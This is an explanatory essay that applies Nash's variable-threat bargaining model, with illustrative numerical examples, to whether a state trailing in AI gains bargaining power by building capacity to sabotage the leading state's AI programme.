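# Nash's variable-threat bargaining model and the building of sabotage capacity by states behind in AI

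## What does a state behind in AI have to bargain with?

The variable-threat bargaining model, published by the American mathematician John Nash in 1953, describes how two parties divide a gain when each can hurt the other. Both sides first choose what they will do if talks fail, then bargain knowing both threats. The side that can do more harm while suffering less itself gets a larger share, even if neither side carries out its threat.

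One state, the leader, has the most advanced AI programme and may stand to gain enormously from it. Another, the trailing state, is behind but can still affect whether and how the leader succeeds. It may own little that the leader wants to buy, but it may be able to use sabotage, cyber attack or escalation of a crisis to lower what the leader gets if the two reach no agreement. This ability is its spoiler capacity. If bargaining works as it does in Nash's model, a trailing state could gain by building spoiler capacity.

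### Who leads and who trails

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI, or more exactly, a handful of American companies do. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to the research group Epoch AI's index of overall model capability. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates are similar. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the gap at six to nine months. The gap looks smallest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest of these have lately been Chinese, and Epoch AI found that the best were about four months behind the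 closed frontier in the first part of 2026.

News reports on whether China is closing its AI gap with the United States changed between September and late November 2026. In September, the Associated Press report *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) described China as catching up fast despite export controls. By late November, American companies had become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed insiders. This had helped to delay the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Its rival Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost access to computing power abroad. A US rule in force since 19 November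 restricts that access.

The leader's advantage is largest in computing power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Wang's more recent figure for total capacity is roughly seven to one. Wang thinks the gap is widening, but these two figures alone don't show that, because they measure different things.

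China also trails in AI for hacking, which matters because its leverage might come from cyber attacks. The British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

The middle AI powers, as Segal calls them, are behind China and include the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. He thinks they might never catch up if AI systems start to speed up their own improvement.

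### Why a few months could matter for a very long time

Some writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, to determine who controls the world's resources for a very long time. For them, seven months could be reason enough to threaten sabotage, though it would be an odd reason in an ordinary industry.

The leading country in AI might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, though, growth might be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as an economy gets larger, so a head start would widen on its own. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson argues that the leader could gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. In his summary for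 the Forethought newsletter, he says the leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output, but only if it tried hard to. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, which is where spoiler capacity would matter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also leaves room for intervention, giving the first AGI project a good chance of decisive superiority "unless quickly checked by other actors".

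William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AGI could make a large advantage permanent, even though empires have always decayed. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, because they cannot fix the values of their successors, and because their institutions drift. AGI could remove all of these limits. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, give that AGI control over the police and the military, and store copies of it in many places. From time to time it could reload the original to check that later versions had not strayed. Two countries could do much the same with a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

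The possibility of such treaties matters for bargaining because a share a weak state wins in negotiation is worth little if the strong state can take it back a decade later. Space settlement might also make shares permanent. MacAskill writes in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* that if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely.

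None of this is certain. MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at a little over one in three, and Segal notes that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, "is not a given". If the sceptics are right, the bargaining theory still applies, but the two sides are negotiating over markets and military balance, and a trailing state has much less reason to take the risks of sabotage.

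### Nash's 1950 solution

The 1953 model builds on an earlier, simpler one that uses four terms. A payoff is a number for how much a side values an outcome. The feasible set is every pair of payoffs the two sides could reach by agreement. The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of that set, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the sides get if bargaining fails.

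In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash took payoffs from the theory of choice under risk. If someone is indifferent between a sure thing and a coin toss between a better and a worse outcome, the sure thing has a payoff halfway between the payoffs of those two outcomes. Comparisons like this fix a person's payoffs except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nash idealised the two bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. They can also agree to a lottery between any two deals, which makes the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

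Which deal will they reach? Nash proposed no story of offers and counter-offers. He wrote down conditions that any reasonable answer should meet and showed that only one answer meets them. Textbooks usually list four axioms:

1. Efficiency. The two do not settle on a deal if another would leave both better off.
2. Symmetry. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
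3. Scale invariance. Measuring one side's payoffs in different units does not change the deal. In the 1950 paper this comes with the theory of payoffs and is not a separate assumption about bargaining.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the two would pick a certain deal from a large set of options. If some of the other options disappear, they still pick it.

The one rule that satisfies all four is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Write *x* and *y* for the payoffs in a deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the payoffs without one. The solution is the feasible pair, at least as good for each side as no deal, with the largest value of

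(*x* − *d*₁) × (*y* − *d*₂).

The proof starts by setting both disagreement payoffs to zero and choosing units so that the feasible point with the largest product of payoffs is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make every point on the line between it and (1, 1) feasible, and some of those points would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric square with one side along the line where payoffs add up to 2. If that square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. The real feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom its solution is also (1, 1).

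In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, can barter small possessions but have no money. In the deal with the largest product of gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill's units and Jack's are not comparable, so the figures don't show that Bill did better.

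Bargaining is simpler to analyze when payoffs come in a common unit, such as money, that one side can transfer to the other. Economists call this transferable utility. Every unit one side gives up is a unit the other receives, so the frontier is a straight line, and the product of the two sides' gains is largest when the gains are equal. Each side therefore gets its fallback plus half of the surplus, which is the amount agreement adds to their combined payoff.

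### A running example

Suppose an agreement between the leader and the trailing power is worth 100 units in total. Without one, the leader gets 80, because it will probably succeed anyway, and the trailing power gets 4. They lose the other 16 to arms spending, duplicated effort and the risk of war. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

The two split the surplus of 16 equally, 8 each, so the leader ends with 88 and the trailing power with 12. The product rule gives the same answer. The product of their gains is 8 × 8 = 64 at this split, compared with 10 × 6 = 60 at 90 and 10, and 5 × 11 = 55 at 85 and 15. The leader would reject an even split of the whole 100 because it can have 80 alone. Equal bargaining skill therefore gives the trailing power half of what the agreement adds, not half of the total.

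This example relies heavily on transferable utility, which may fit the long-term future badly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two groups have different ideals. One wants a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation and would be content with the Milky Way. The other wants as much wellbeing as possible and takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each gets almost everything it could have hoped for, so there is no fixed total of 100 to divide. A fixed total is a better approximation for two states that mostly want power over each other.

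### Two kinds of leverage

With a total of 100, the rule for the trailing power's share comes down to one line:

share = (100 − the leader's fallback + its own fallback) ÷ 2.

It can therefore raise its share in two ways. It can improve its own fallback, by building better models, buying or making more chips, or finding other partners to trade with. Or it can worsen the leader's fallback, and that is what spoiler capacity is for. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to deter any state's bid for AI dominance with the prospect of sabotage, relies on this second kind of leverage. If we ignore for now what either costs, six units' worth of one buys exactly as much as six units' worth of the other:

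| | Fallbacks (leader, trailing power) | Surplus | Agreement (leader, trailing power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80, 4 | 16 | 88, 12 |
| Trailing power improves its own fallback by 6 | 80, 10 | 10 | 85, 15 |
| Trailing power worsens the leader's fallback by 6 | 74, 4 | 22 | 85, 15 |

The two sides get the same shares in the second and third rows, but if talks break down, they have a combined 90 in the second row and only 78 in the third. A state that invests in its own AI programme still benefits from it if no agreement is reached, while a state that invests only in sabotage is left with a weapon and a more dangerous world. The two kinds of investment can overlap, since a stronger AI programme also makes for better cyber weapons.

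The leader can use the same methods. American chip controls, whatever their purpose, probably lower what China can get without an agreement. If such controls cut the trailing power's fallback in the example from 4 to 2, its share drops from 12 to 11.

Strictly speaking, Nash's 1950 theory does not cover the third row of the table. He restricted it to cases in which neither side can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, so neither side chooses the disagreement point. His 1953 model drops that restriction and lets each side choose its threat. The questions for a trailing state are then whether it is rational to build the capacity to make the leader's fallback worse, given what that costs and how the leader may respond, and how much more than 12 the state would get if it did.

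## How does Nash's 1953 model turn threats into shares?

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) deals with two people whose interests partly conflict and who can make enforceable agreements. They still divide the gains by the product rule, but their own threats now determine the disagreement point.

### From threats to demands

Suppose the two states in the running example each have two options if talks fail. The leader can keep trading with the trailing power or cut it off. The trailing power can leave the leader's AI programme alone or sabotage it. Cutting off trade costs the leader 1 unit and the trailing power 3. Sabotage costs the leader 10 and the trailing power 4. These numbers are as illustrative as the earlier ones, and an agreement is still worth 100 in total. The payoffs if talks fail, with the leader's first, are then:

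| | Trailing power refrains | Trailing power sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps trading | 80, 4 | 70, 0 |
| Leader cuts off trade | 79, 1 | 69, −3 |

The negotiation has four steps:

1. Each side commits to a threat strategy without seeing the other's. This can be one of its options or a lottery over several.
2. Each side learns the other's threat. The two threats together fix the disagreement point.
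3. Each side, again independently, demands a payoff for itself.
4. If some feasible deal gives both sides at least what they demanded, each gets its demand. Otherwise both must carry out their threats.

Real diplomats don't negotiate like this, and Nash knew that no formal game could include every bargaining device. But he required that each participant still be able to "utilize all the essential strengths of his position" (quoted in Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989).

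Both sides can foresee how the later steps will go, so solving the model starts near the end, with what each side would demand given a pair of threats.

Suppose the threats would leave the leader with 80 and the trailing power with 4, and the leader demands 90 while the trailing power demands 10. The demands add up to 100, so both get what they asked for. Neither has a reason to change, because asking for less gives units away and asking for more makes the demands incompatible, which leaves the two sides with 80 and 4. The same is true of 85 and 15, 95 and 5, and any other split of the 100 that leaves neither side below its fallback. Each of these splits is an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. There are even equilibria in which both sides demand so much that neither can rescue the deal by itself, so at this point the model predicts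 almost nothing.

Nash got around this by blurring the edge of the feasible set, which he called smoothing the game. If the two sides are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, the chance that their demands are compatible is 1 well inside the frontier and 0 well outside it, and it drops steeply but smoothly in a thin band between. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, a seminar held when Nash received his Nobel prize, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) explain that the blur can represent uncertainty about what the players know or about their utility scales.

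Each side now has to weigh a larger demand against a larger risk of losing the deal. At 90 and 10, the leader would lose 10 units if the deal fell through, and the trailing power would lose 6. Asking for one more unit adds the same risk whichever side does it, because the risk depends only on the sum of the demands. Since the leader has more to lose, a risk just high enough to stop the trailing power from asking for more is high enough to make the leader ask for less. The demands can settle only where both sides have the same amount to lose, which is at 88 and 12.

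In symbols, let *h* be the chance that the demands are compatible. Each side chooses its demand to maximise *h* times its gain over the disagreement point. At the best demand,

*h* = gain × (the rate at which *h* falls as that side demands more).

With transferable utility, the rate is the same for both sides, so their gains must be equal. If the frontier is curved, the two rates differ in proportion to its slope. In both cases, the demands converge on the deal with the largest product of gains, the 1950 solution, as the blur shrinks to nothing.

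The product rule doesn't depend on this device. Binmore and colleagues also describe a model in which the sides take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance that talks break down for good. As that chance shrinks, the agreement again approaches the deal with the largest product.

### Why only the difference counts

Now for the threats. With transferable utility, this part of the calculation takes a few lines. Let *S* be the most the two sides can get together, here 100. As before, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two fallbacks. The earlier rule for dividing the surplus then gives

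leader's share = (*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2,

trailing power's share = (*S* − *d*₁ + *d*₂)/2.

The fallbacks affect the shares only through the difference between them, so a threat that lowers both by 20 leaves the shares unchanged. The leader therefore wants *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible, and the trailing power wants it as small as possible. Each cares about its own fallback only because it affects this difference.

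This contest is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. John von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many options has a minimax value, provided the players can use lotteries. Here that value is a number *D*. The leader has a threat that keeps the difference at *D* or above whatever the trailing power does, and the trailing power has a threat that keeps it at *D* or below. The final shares are

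(*S* + *D*)/2 for the leader and (*S* − *D*)/2 for the trailing power.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with this simple way of writing Nash's solution.

For the running example, subtract the trailing power's payoff from the leader's in each cell of the earlier table:

| | Trailing power refrains | Trailing power sabotages |
|---|---|---|
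| Leader keeps trading | 76 | 70 |
| Leader cuts off trade | 78 | 72 |

Whatever the other side threatens, the leader does better by threatening to cut off trade, and the trailing power does better by threatening sabotage. So *D* is 72, and the shares are 86 and 14. The disagreement point gives the same result. If carried out, the two threats would leave the leader with 69 and the trailing power with −3, so the surplus from agreement is 34. Adding half of that, 17, to each fallback gives 86 and 14.

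Cutting off trade always lowers the leader's own fallback by 1, and sabotage always lowers the trailing power's by 4, so neither side would choose these options if it cared only about its own fallback. But if the trailing power didn't threaten sabotage, to avoid that loss, while the leader threatened to cut off trade, the difference between the two fallbacks would be 78 and the trailing power would get 11 instead of 14.

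A threat raises the threatener's share by half of its net harm, which is the victim's loss minus the threatener's own. The net harm of sabotage is 10 − 4 = 6, so threatening it adds 3 to the trailing power's share. The net harm of cutting off trade is 3 − 1 = 2, so the leading power's threat to do so takes 1 away. The trailing power would get 12 units if neither side made threats, so it gets 14 with both threats.

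### A game that only looks symmetrical

Stronger threats can be hard to spot. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example with two players, whom we can call Row and Column after what they choose. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The players seem evenly matched, so splitting the best total of 3 evenly looks like the obvious answer. Either player could get 2 of the 3. The most either can guarantee itself is an average payoff of 0, which Row does by tossing a fair coin between top and bottom, and Column by choosing left with probability 2/3.

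Row finishes 1 ahead of Column by playing top and 1 behind by playing bottom, whatever Column does. So Row alone determines who comes out ahead, and Column can change only whether both do well or both do badly. Row therefore threatens to play top, which makes *D* equal to 1 and the shares 2 for Row and 1 for Column.

Row's coin toss would be a poor threat. It is the best way to protect Row's own payoff, but it makes the average difference 0, which leads to an even split in which Row would give up half a unit.

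Some threats don't increase a player's share. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, Row can choose an outcome that gives both players 3, or one that gives Row 0 and Column 1. Column has no choice. Row could threaten the second outcome, but carrying out the threat would lose Row 3 and Column only 2. Row's payoff minus Column's is 0 in the first outcome and −1 in the second, so Row does best without the threat, and each player gets 3.

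An older method of Shapley's would give Row 4 and Column 2 in this game. It starts from what each player can guarantee itself, which is 3 for Row and 1 for Column, and splits the rest evenly. This counts the harm Row could do to Column but ignores what Row would lose by doing it. Kohlberg and Neyman reject the method as a way of analysing threats for this reason. If a trailing state expects heavy retaliation, its sabotage might look valuable under the older method but be worthless under Nash's.

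### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same division by splitting each payoff into two parts. A player's payoff always equals half the two players' total plus half the difference between its payoff and the other's. The half-total is the same for both players, so both want it as large as possible. The half-difference is a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the largest possible half-total plus the minimax value of the half-difference game.

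In one example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. One seller makes $1 profit per hot dog and the other makes $2. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Total daily profit is highest, at $240, when the low-margin seller takes the airport and earns $40 while the high-margin seller has the beach to itself and earns $200.

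But the low-margin seller can threaten to go to the beach as well. If both went there, the low-margin seller would earn $50 and its rival $100. This is the minimax outcome of the game in differences, so *D* is −50 from the low-margin seller's side. The low-margin seller's share is therefore (240 − 50)/2 = $95 and the high-margin seller's is (240 + 50)/2 = $145, with the high-margin seller paying its rival $55 a day to stay at the airport. The threat of ordinary competition more than doubles what the weaker seller earns. A trailing state could also make threats other than sabotage, such as competing in ways that hurt the leader more than itself.

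With two players and transferable utility, several other bargaining rules give the same shares as Nash's. Kalai and Kalai point out that this is true of the rules behind the variable-threat solutions that Howard Raiffa built in 1953 and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal built in 1978. A value that Reinhard Selten derived from axioms in 1960 also gives these shares. This agreement is some reason to take the formula seriously, but it isn't evidence about how states behave. Kalai and Kalai mostly have in mind an arbitrator looking for a fair and efficient outcome, and they don't offer their value as a description of real bargaining.

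### When one side cannot simply pay the other

Without transferable utility, the frontier can be a curve. Write it as *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the leader's payoff and *y* is the trailing power's. Nash's deal maximises (*x* − *d*₁) × (*f*(*x*) − *d*₂). Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

(*y* − *d*₂)/(*x* − *d*₁) = −*f*′(*x*).

The left-hand side is the slope of the line from the disagreement point to the deal. The right-hand side is the steepness of the frontier at the deal, which is how much the trailing power must give up for the leader to gain one more unit. So the line must rise as steeply as the frontier falls at the deal.

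Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, *x*² + *y*² = 100². It bulges outward, as it might if the two sides wanted rather different things and could both get most of them. If the threats would leave the leader with 50 and the trailing power with 20, the deal gives them 80 and 60. The line from (50, 20) to (80, 60) goes up 40 and across 30, a slope of 4/3, and the circle's steepness at (80, 60) is 80/60, also 4/3.

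Suppose the trailing power switches to a more destructive threat that would leave the leader with 35 and itself with 0. The deal stays at 80 and 60, because the point (35, 0) lies on the same line. Compared with the old threat, carrying out this one would lower the trailing power's payoff by another 20 and the leader's by only another 15. With transferable utility, the switch would get the trailing power a worse deal. Here it makes no difference, because at this deal one unit for the leader trades against 4/3 units for the trailing power. If the switch lowered the leader's payoff by more than 15, the trailing power would get a better deal.

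Side 1 therefore still tries to raise a difference that side 2 tries to lower, but the difference is now weighted. It is *k* × *d*₁ − *d*₂, where *k* is the steepness of the frontier at the final deal. With transferable utility, *k* is always 1. On a curved frontier, *k* depends on the deal, which depends on the threats, so all three have to be found together.

To do this, let *x*(*t*₁, *t*₂) be the leader's payoff in the deal that follows when the leader threatens *t*₁ and the trailing power threatens *t*₂. Every such deal lies on the frontier, where a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. The choice of threats is therefore still a contest between directly opposed interests. A pair of optimal threats, *t*₁\* and *t*₂\*, satisfies

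*x*(*t*₁, *t*₂\*) ≤ *x*(*t*₁\*, *t*₂\*) ≤ *x*(*t*₁\*, *t*₂)

for every other threat *t*₁ or *t*₂. Mathematicians call this a saddle point, because the middle of a saddle is the highest point in one direction and the lowest in the other. Here, the leader cannot raise its payoff by changing its own threat, and the trailing power cannot lower the leader's payoff by changing its own.

Nash proved that such a pair always exists if each side has finitely many options and can use lotteries. The geometry helps explain why. If we draw the line just described from every point of the frontier down into the feasible set, the lines never cross there, so all the disagreement points that lead to at least 80 for the leader lie on one side of a single line. If two different threats would each secure the leader at least 80, a lottery between them would too, which is the property an existence proof needs.

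There may be several pairs of optimal threats, but they all lead to the same deal. Suppose one pair gave the leader 80 and another gave it 75. If the leader used its threat from the first pair and the trailing power used its threat from the second, the leader would get at least 80 whatever the trailing power did, and at most 75 whatever the leader did, which is impossible. In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, for instance, Column may threaten left or right, and the shares are 2 and 1 either way.

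So neither side gains by waiting to see the other's threat before choosing its own. The leader's optimal threat secures its payoff even if the trailing power knows the threat in advance, and the same is true of the trailing power's optimal threat.

Tesfatsion (1975) notes in *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions* that people seldom flip coins in real economic bargaining, including trade negotiations between two nations. She gives conditions under which neither the deal nor the threats require lotteries. The running example needs none, since each state has one threat that is best whatever the other does.

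### The same answer from axioms

Nash also derived his solution without modelling how the two sides make demands. He kept his earlier conditions for a reasonable bargain and added two more, which Kuhn and colleagues summarise. The first is that a side cannot improve its result by giving up some of its strategies. The second amounts to assuming that each side has an optimal threat, which it could keep as its only option without ending up worse off.

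Suppose the whole game is worth 86 to the leader. If the leader discards everything except its optimal threat, the game is still worth 86 to it. Suppose the trailing power then loses all but one of its threats, whichever one remains. Losing options cannot help the trailing power, and since the two sides always reach an efficient deal, it cannot hurt the leader. Each side now has a single threat, so the disagreement point is fixed and the 1950 rule applies. The leader's optimal threat must therefore give it at least 86 against every threat the trailing power could make. The same argument from the other side shows that the trailing power has a threat that limits the leader to 86, and these two threats form the saddle point.

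Nash thought of the axioms and the negotiation model as complementary, and wrote that "each helps to justify and clarify the other". For example, the model helps justify the axiom that a side can't gain by throwing away strategies. In many real disputes a side does gain by giving up the option to retreat, because its opponent then believes that it won't back down. The axiom is plausible in Nash's theory only because each side can already commit itself to any threat it likes, so destroying its alternatives adds nothing.

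### What the result assumes

Like Nash's 1950 theory, the model requires full information, but about threats as well as preferences. Kalai and Kalai extended the formula to players with private information, but only about facts that the players can both check afterwards, such as the weather. A secret ability to sabotage fits this condition poorly, because if the two states reach a deal and neither uses the weapon, they may never find out whether it would have worked.

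Agreements must also be enforceable, so that the trailing power can count on its 14 units. Kuhn and colleagues describe Nash's theory as depending on an umpire who enforces both contracts and commitments, but sovereign states have no such umpire.

The model needs an umpire to enforce the threats as well as the deal. Suppose talks fail in the running example and the leader cuts off trade. The trailing power would then get a payoff of 1 if it did nothing and −3 if it carried out the sabotage, so it would prefer to do nothing. Nash wrote that for a threat by A against B to succeed, A must "be compelled to carry out his threat if B fails to comply", since A would not usually want to do so otherwise. If the leader doubts that anything compels the trailing power to act, it has little reason to make concessions in response to the threat.

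When all of these conditions hold, the two sides agree and neither carries out its threat. The smoothed version leaves a small chance that their demands clash, but that chance vanishes as the smoothing is removed. The trailing power gets its 14 units without sabotaging anything, and the leader never cuts off trade. An outside observer would see only a peaceful agreement, with terms slightly better for the weaker side than its own fallback and the gains from agreement could explain.

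Nash's model also assumes that threats don't shrink the feasible set. Whatever the two states threaten, an agreement is still worth 100. This is reasonable if a threat is only a choice among things a state can already do. But a state may first have to build the capacity for sabotage, and the money it spends is gone even if talks succeed. If its preparations also push the leader into costly defences, the two have even less to divide.

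## When is a capacity for sabotage worth its cost?

In the running example, sabotage reduces the leader's payoff by 10 units and the trailing power's by 4. A much stronger capacity might reduce the leader's payoff by 44 and the trailing power's still by only 4. This calculation leaves aside the leader's threat to cut off trade. If talks failed and the sabotage went ahead, the leader would have 36 instead of 80, and the trailing power 0 instead of 4. An agreement would then add 64, split equally, for final shares of 68 and 32. Without the sabotage, the shares would be 88 and 12. The trailing power therefore gains 20, which is half the difference between the leader's loss of 44 and its own loss of 4.

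The trailing power should therefore pay up to 20 for this capacity and no more. Its share of the deal rises by only half the harm but falls by the full cost, *c*. The money is gone with or without a deal, so it lowers both the trailing power's fallback, *d*₂, and the total that the two sides can reach together, *S*, by *c*. The trailing power's share, (*S* − *d*₁ + *d*₂)/2, therefore falls by exactly *c*, and the leader bears none of the cost.

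The 4 units that the trailing power would lose by carrying out the sabotage lower its fallback but not the total, so they reduce its share by only 2. A unit spent on building a weapon therefore reduces its owner's share by twice as much as a unit the owner would lose by using it.

If *H* is the harm to the leader and *L* the trailing power's own loss, the capacity is worth

(*H* − *L*)/2 − *c*.

A state can usually choose how much capacity to build. It should keep building until half the extra net harm equals the extra cost, which means that each extra unit of spending has to buy at least two extra units of net harm. Returns probably diminish, because a state would pick the easiest targets first. For example:

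| Spending | Net harm | Rise in share | Rise in share minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 38 | 19 | 7 |
| 16 | 40 | 20 | 4 |

Here the trailing power should stop at 8. Going on to 12 would add 6 units of net harm, which is worth 3, at a cost of 4.

The state's total spending has to pay off, not just the last unit it spends. If it first had to spend 10 on staff and facilities that could do no harm by themselves, even the best row of the table would leave it 2 units worse off, and it shouldn't start. A state that has cyber forces for other reasons has already paid for much of this, so it could threaten an AI programme cheaply.

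### If the leader can hit back

Suppose the leader can retaliate by taking 24 from the trailing power at a cost of 4 to itself. The net harm of retaliation is 20, so it shifts 10 units back to the leader:

| Threats | Fallbacks (leader, trailing power) | Agreement (leader, trailing power) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 4 | 88, 12 |
| Sabotage only | 36, 0 | 68, 32 |
| Sabotage and retaliation | 32, −24 | 78, 22 |
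| The leader's threat only | 76, −20 | 98, 2 |

Whether this makes sabotage a worse investment depends on when the leader could use its threat. If the leader could use it without being sabotaged first, the trailing power would get only 2 without a sabotage capacity and 22 with one, so the capacity is still worth 20, and if anything the trailing power needs it more. But if the leader would retaliate only after sabotage, perhaps because its public or its allies wouldn't accept an unprovoked attack, the trailing power would get 12 without the capacity, which is then worth only 10. If the retaliation did more than 40 units of net harm, threatening sabotage would make the trailing power's deal worse.

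Kohlberg and Neyman use the same reasoning to study corruption. In their model, a regulator whose approval many people need could extract about a quarter of everything those people produce. If withholding approval without a valid reason carried an expected punishment worth half the lost output, the regulator could extract only about a sixteenth. With two parties, the effect is smaller, and a punishment worth half the harm halves the gain from a threat.

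### Catching up or spoiling

Lowering the leader's fallback payoff by one unit helps the trailing power as much as raising its own by one unit, so the choice between catching up and sabotage depends on which costs less per unit.

Suppose the trailing power could spend 2 units on either better AI models, which would raise its own fallback by 6, or a small sabotage capacity, which would lower the leader's fallback by 10 and its own by 2. The models would raise its share by 3, while the sabotage capacity would raise it by 4, so the sabotage capacity is the better buy. With diminishing returns, the trailing power might buy some of each, until another unit of spending on either would bring the same gain.

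This ranking can reverse if talks might fail. Suppose they fail one time in five, and the trailing power then has to carry out its threat. The better models would be worth 3.6 on average (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6), and the sabotage 2.8 (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2). More generally, if talks fail with probability *q*, raising the trailing power's own fallback payoff by one unit is worth (1 + *q*)/2 to it, and raising the harm to the leader by one unit is worth (1 − *q*)/2. At *q* = 0.2, sabotage has to cost a third less per unit to be as good an investment, even if carrying it out does not hurt the trailing power.

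A stronger AI programme might also make an agreement more valuable, for instance by giving the trailing state more to contribute to joint research, and the trailing state would get half of that increase too. But the leader keeps improving. If the trailing state has to spend heavily just to keep the gap from growing, a capacity for sabotage could still be much cheaper than catching up.

### Sabotage against defences

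The model so far has treated sabotage as certain to succeed. The leader can make success less likely by hardening, which means spending on security, backups and spare capacity. Let *s* be what the trailing power spends on sabotage and *h* what the leader spends on hardening, and suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + *h*). The chance of success is then 50 percent if both spend the same amount and 75 percent if the trailing power spends three times as much as the leader.

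Successful sabotage still does 40 units of net harm, and to keep things simple, a failed attempt costs neither side anything. The expected net harm is then 40 × *s*/(*s* + *h*), and half of it moves from the leader's share to the trailing power's. After paying for their preparations, the two sides get

trailing power: 12 + 20 × *s*/(*s* + *h*) − *s*,

leader: 88 − 20 × *s*/(*s* + *h*) − *h*.

Each side keeps spending until one more unit would improve its deal by one unit. For the trailing power this happens when 20*h*/(*s* + *h*)² = 1, and for the leader when 20*s*/(*s* + *h*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only when each side spends 5. Sabotage would then succeed half the time, so the deal gives the leader 78 and the trailing power 22. Subtracting their spending leaves them with 73 and 17. Between them, they have wasted 10 units on a weapon that the trailing power doesn't use and a defence against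 it.

The trailing power is only 5 units better off than if neither side had spent anything. With this formula, its net gain is always an eighth of the net harm, compared with a half when sabotage is free and certain to work. The leader loses 15 units, 10 from a worse deal and 5 from spending on hardening.

Both sides would gain from a cap on spending. If each spent 1 instead of 5, sabotage would still have an even chance of success, and the leader would have 77 and the trailing power 21. But if the leader kept to the cap, the trailing power would do best to spend about 3.5. That would give its sabotage a 78 percent chance of success and raise its payoff from 21 to 24. The leader has as much reason to cheat. Inspections could help in principle, but they are awkward for secret weapons, because showing an inspector a weakness in the leader's systems might also tell the leader what to repair.

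A complete ban would also leave the trailing power worse off, because it would restore the original shares of 88 for the leader and 12 for the trailing power, which already gets 17 from the arms race. The trailing power would want at least 5 units to give up sabotage, and the leader would pay up to 15 to be rid of it. A payment of 10 would leave them with 78 and 22, 5 more each than in the arms race. But once the trailing power had the money and the leader had stopped hardening, even a tiny sabotage effort would be certain to succeed under the formula.

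Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, find the same problem with arms in general. If neither side had weapons, either could take nearly everything by acquiring just a few, so both arm. Both would be better off with an even split and no arms, but they still arm when no authority can enforce such an agreement.

### How much depends on the formula

Economists call a formula such as *s*/(*s* + *h*) a contest success function. It gives each side's chance of winning based on what both spend. This ratio formula is the most common one in the economics of conflict, partly because it makes the algebra easy. Using a different formula changes the results of the race over sabotage a good deal.

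In one variation, *s*ᵐ/(*s*ᵐ + *h*ᵐ), the number *m* sets how decisive an advantage in spending is. When *m* is lower, outspending the other side helps less, so both spend less. If *m* is one half, each side in the running example would spend 2.5, and they would end with 75.5 and 19.5.

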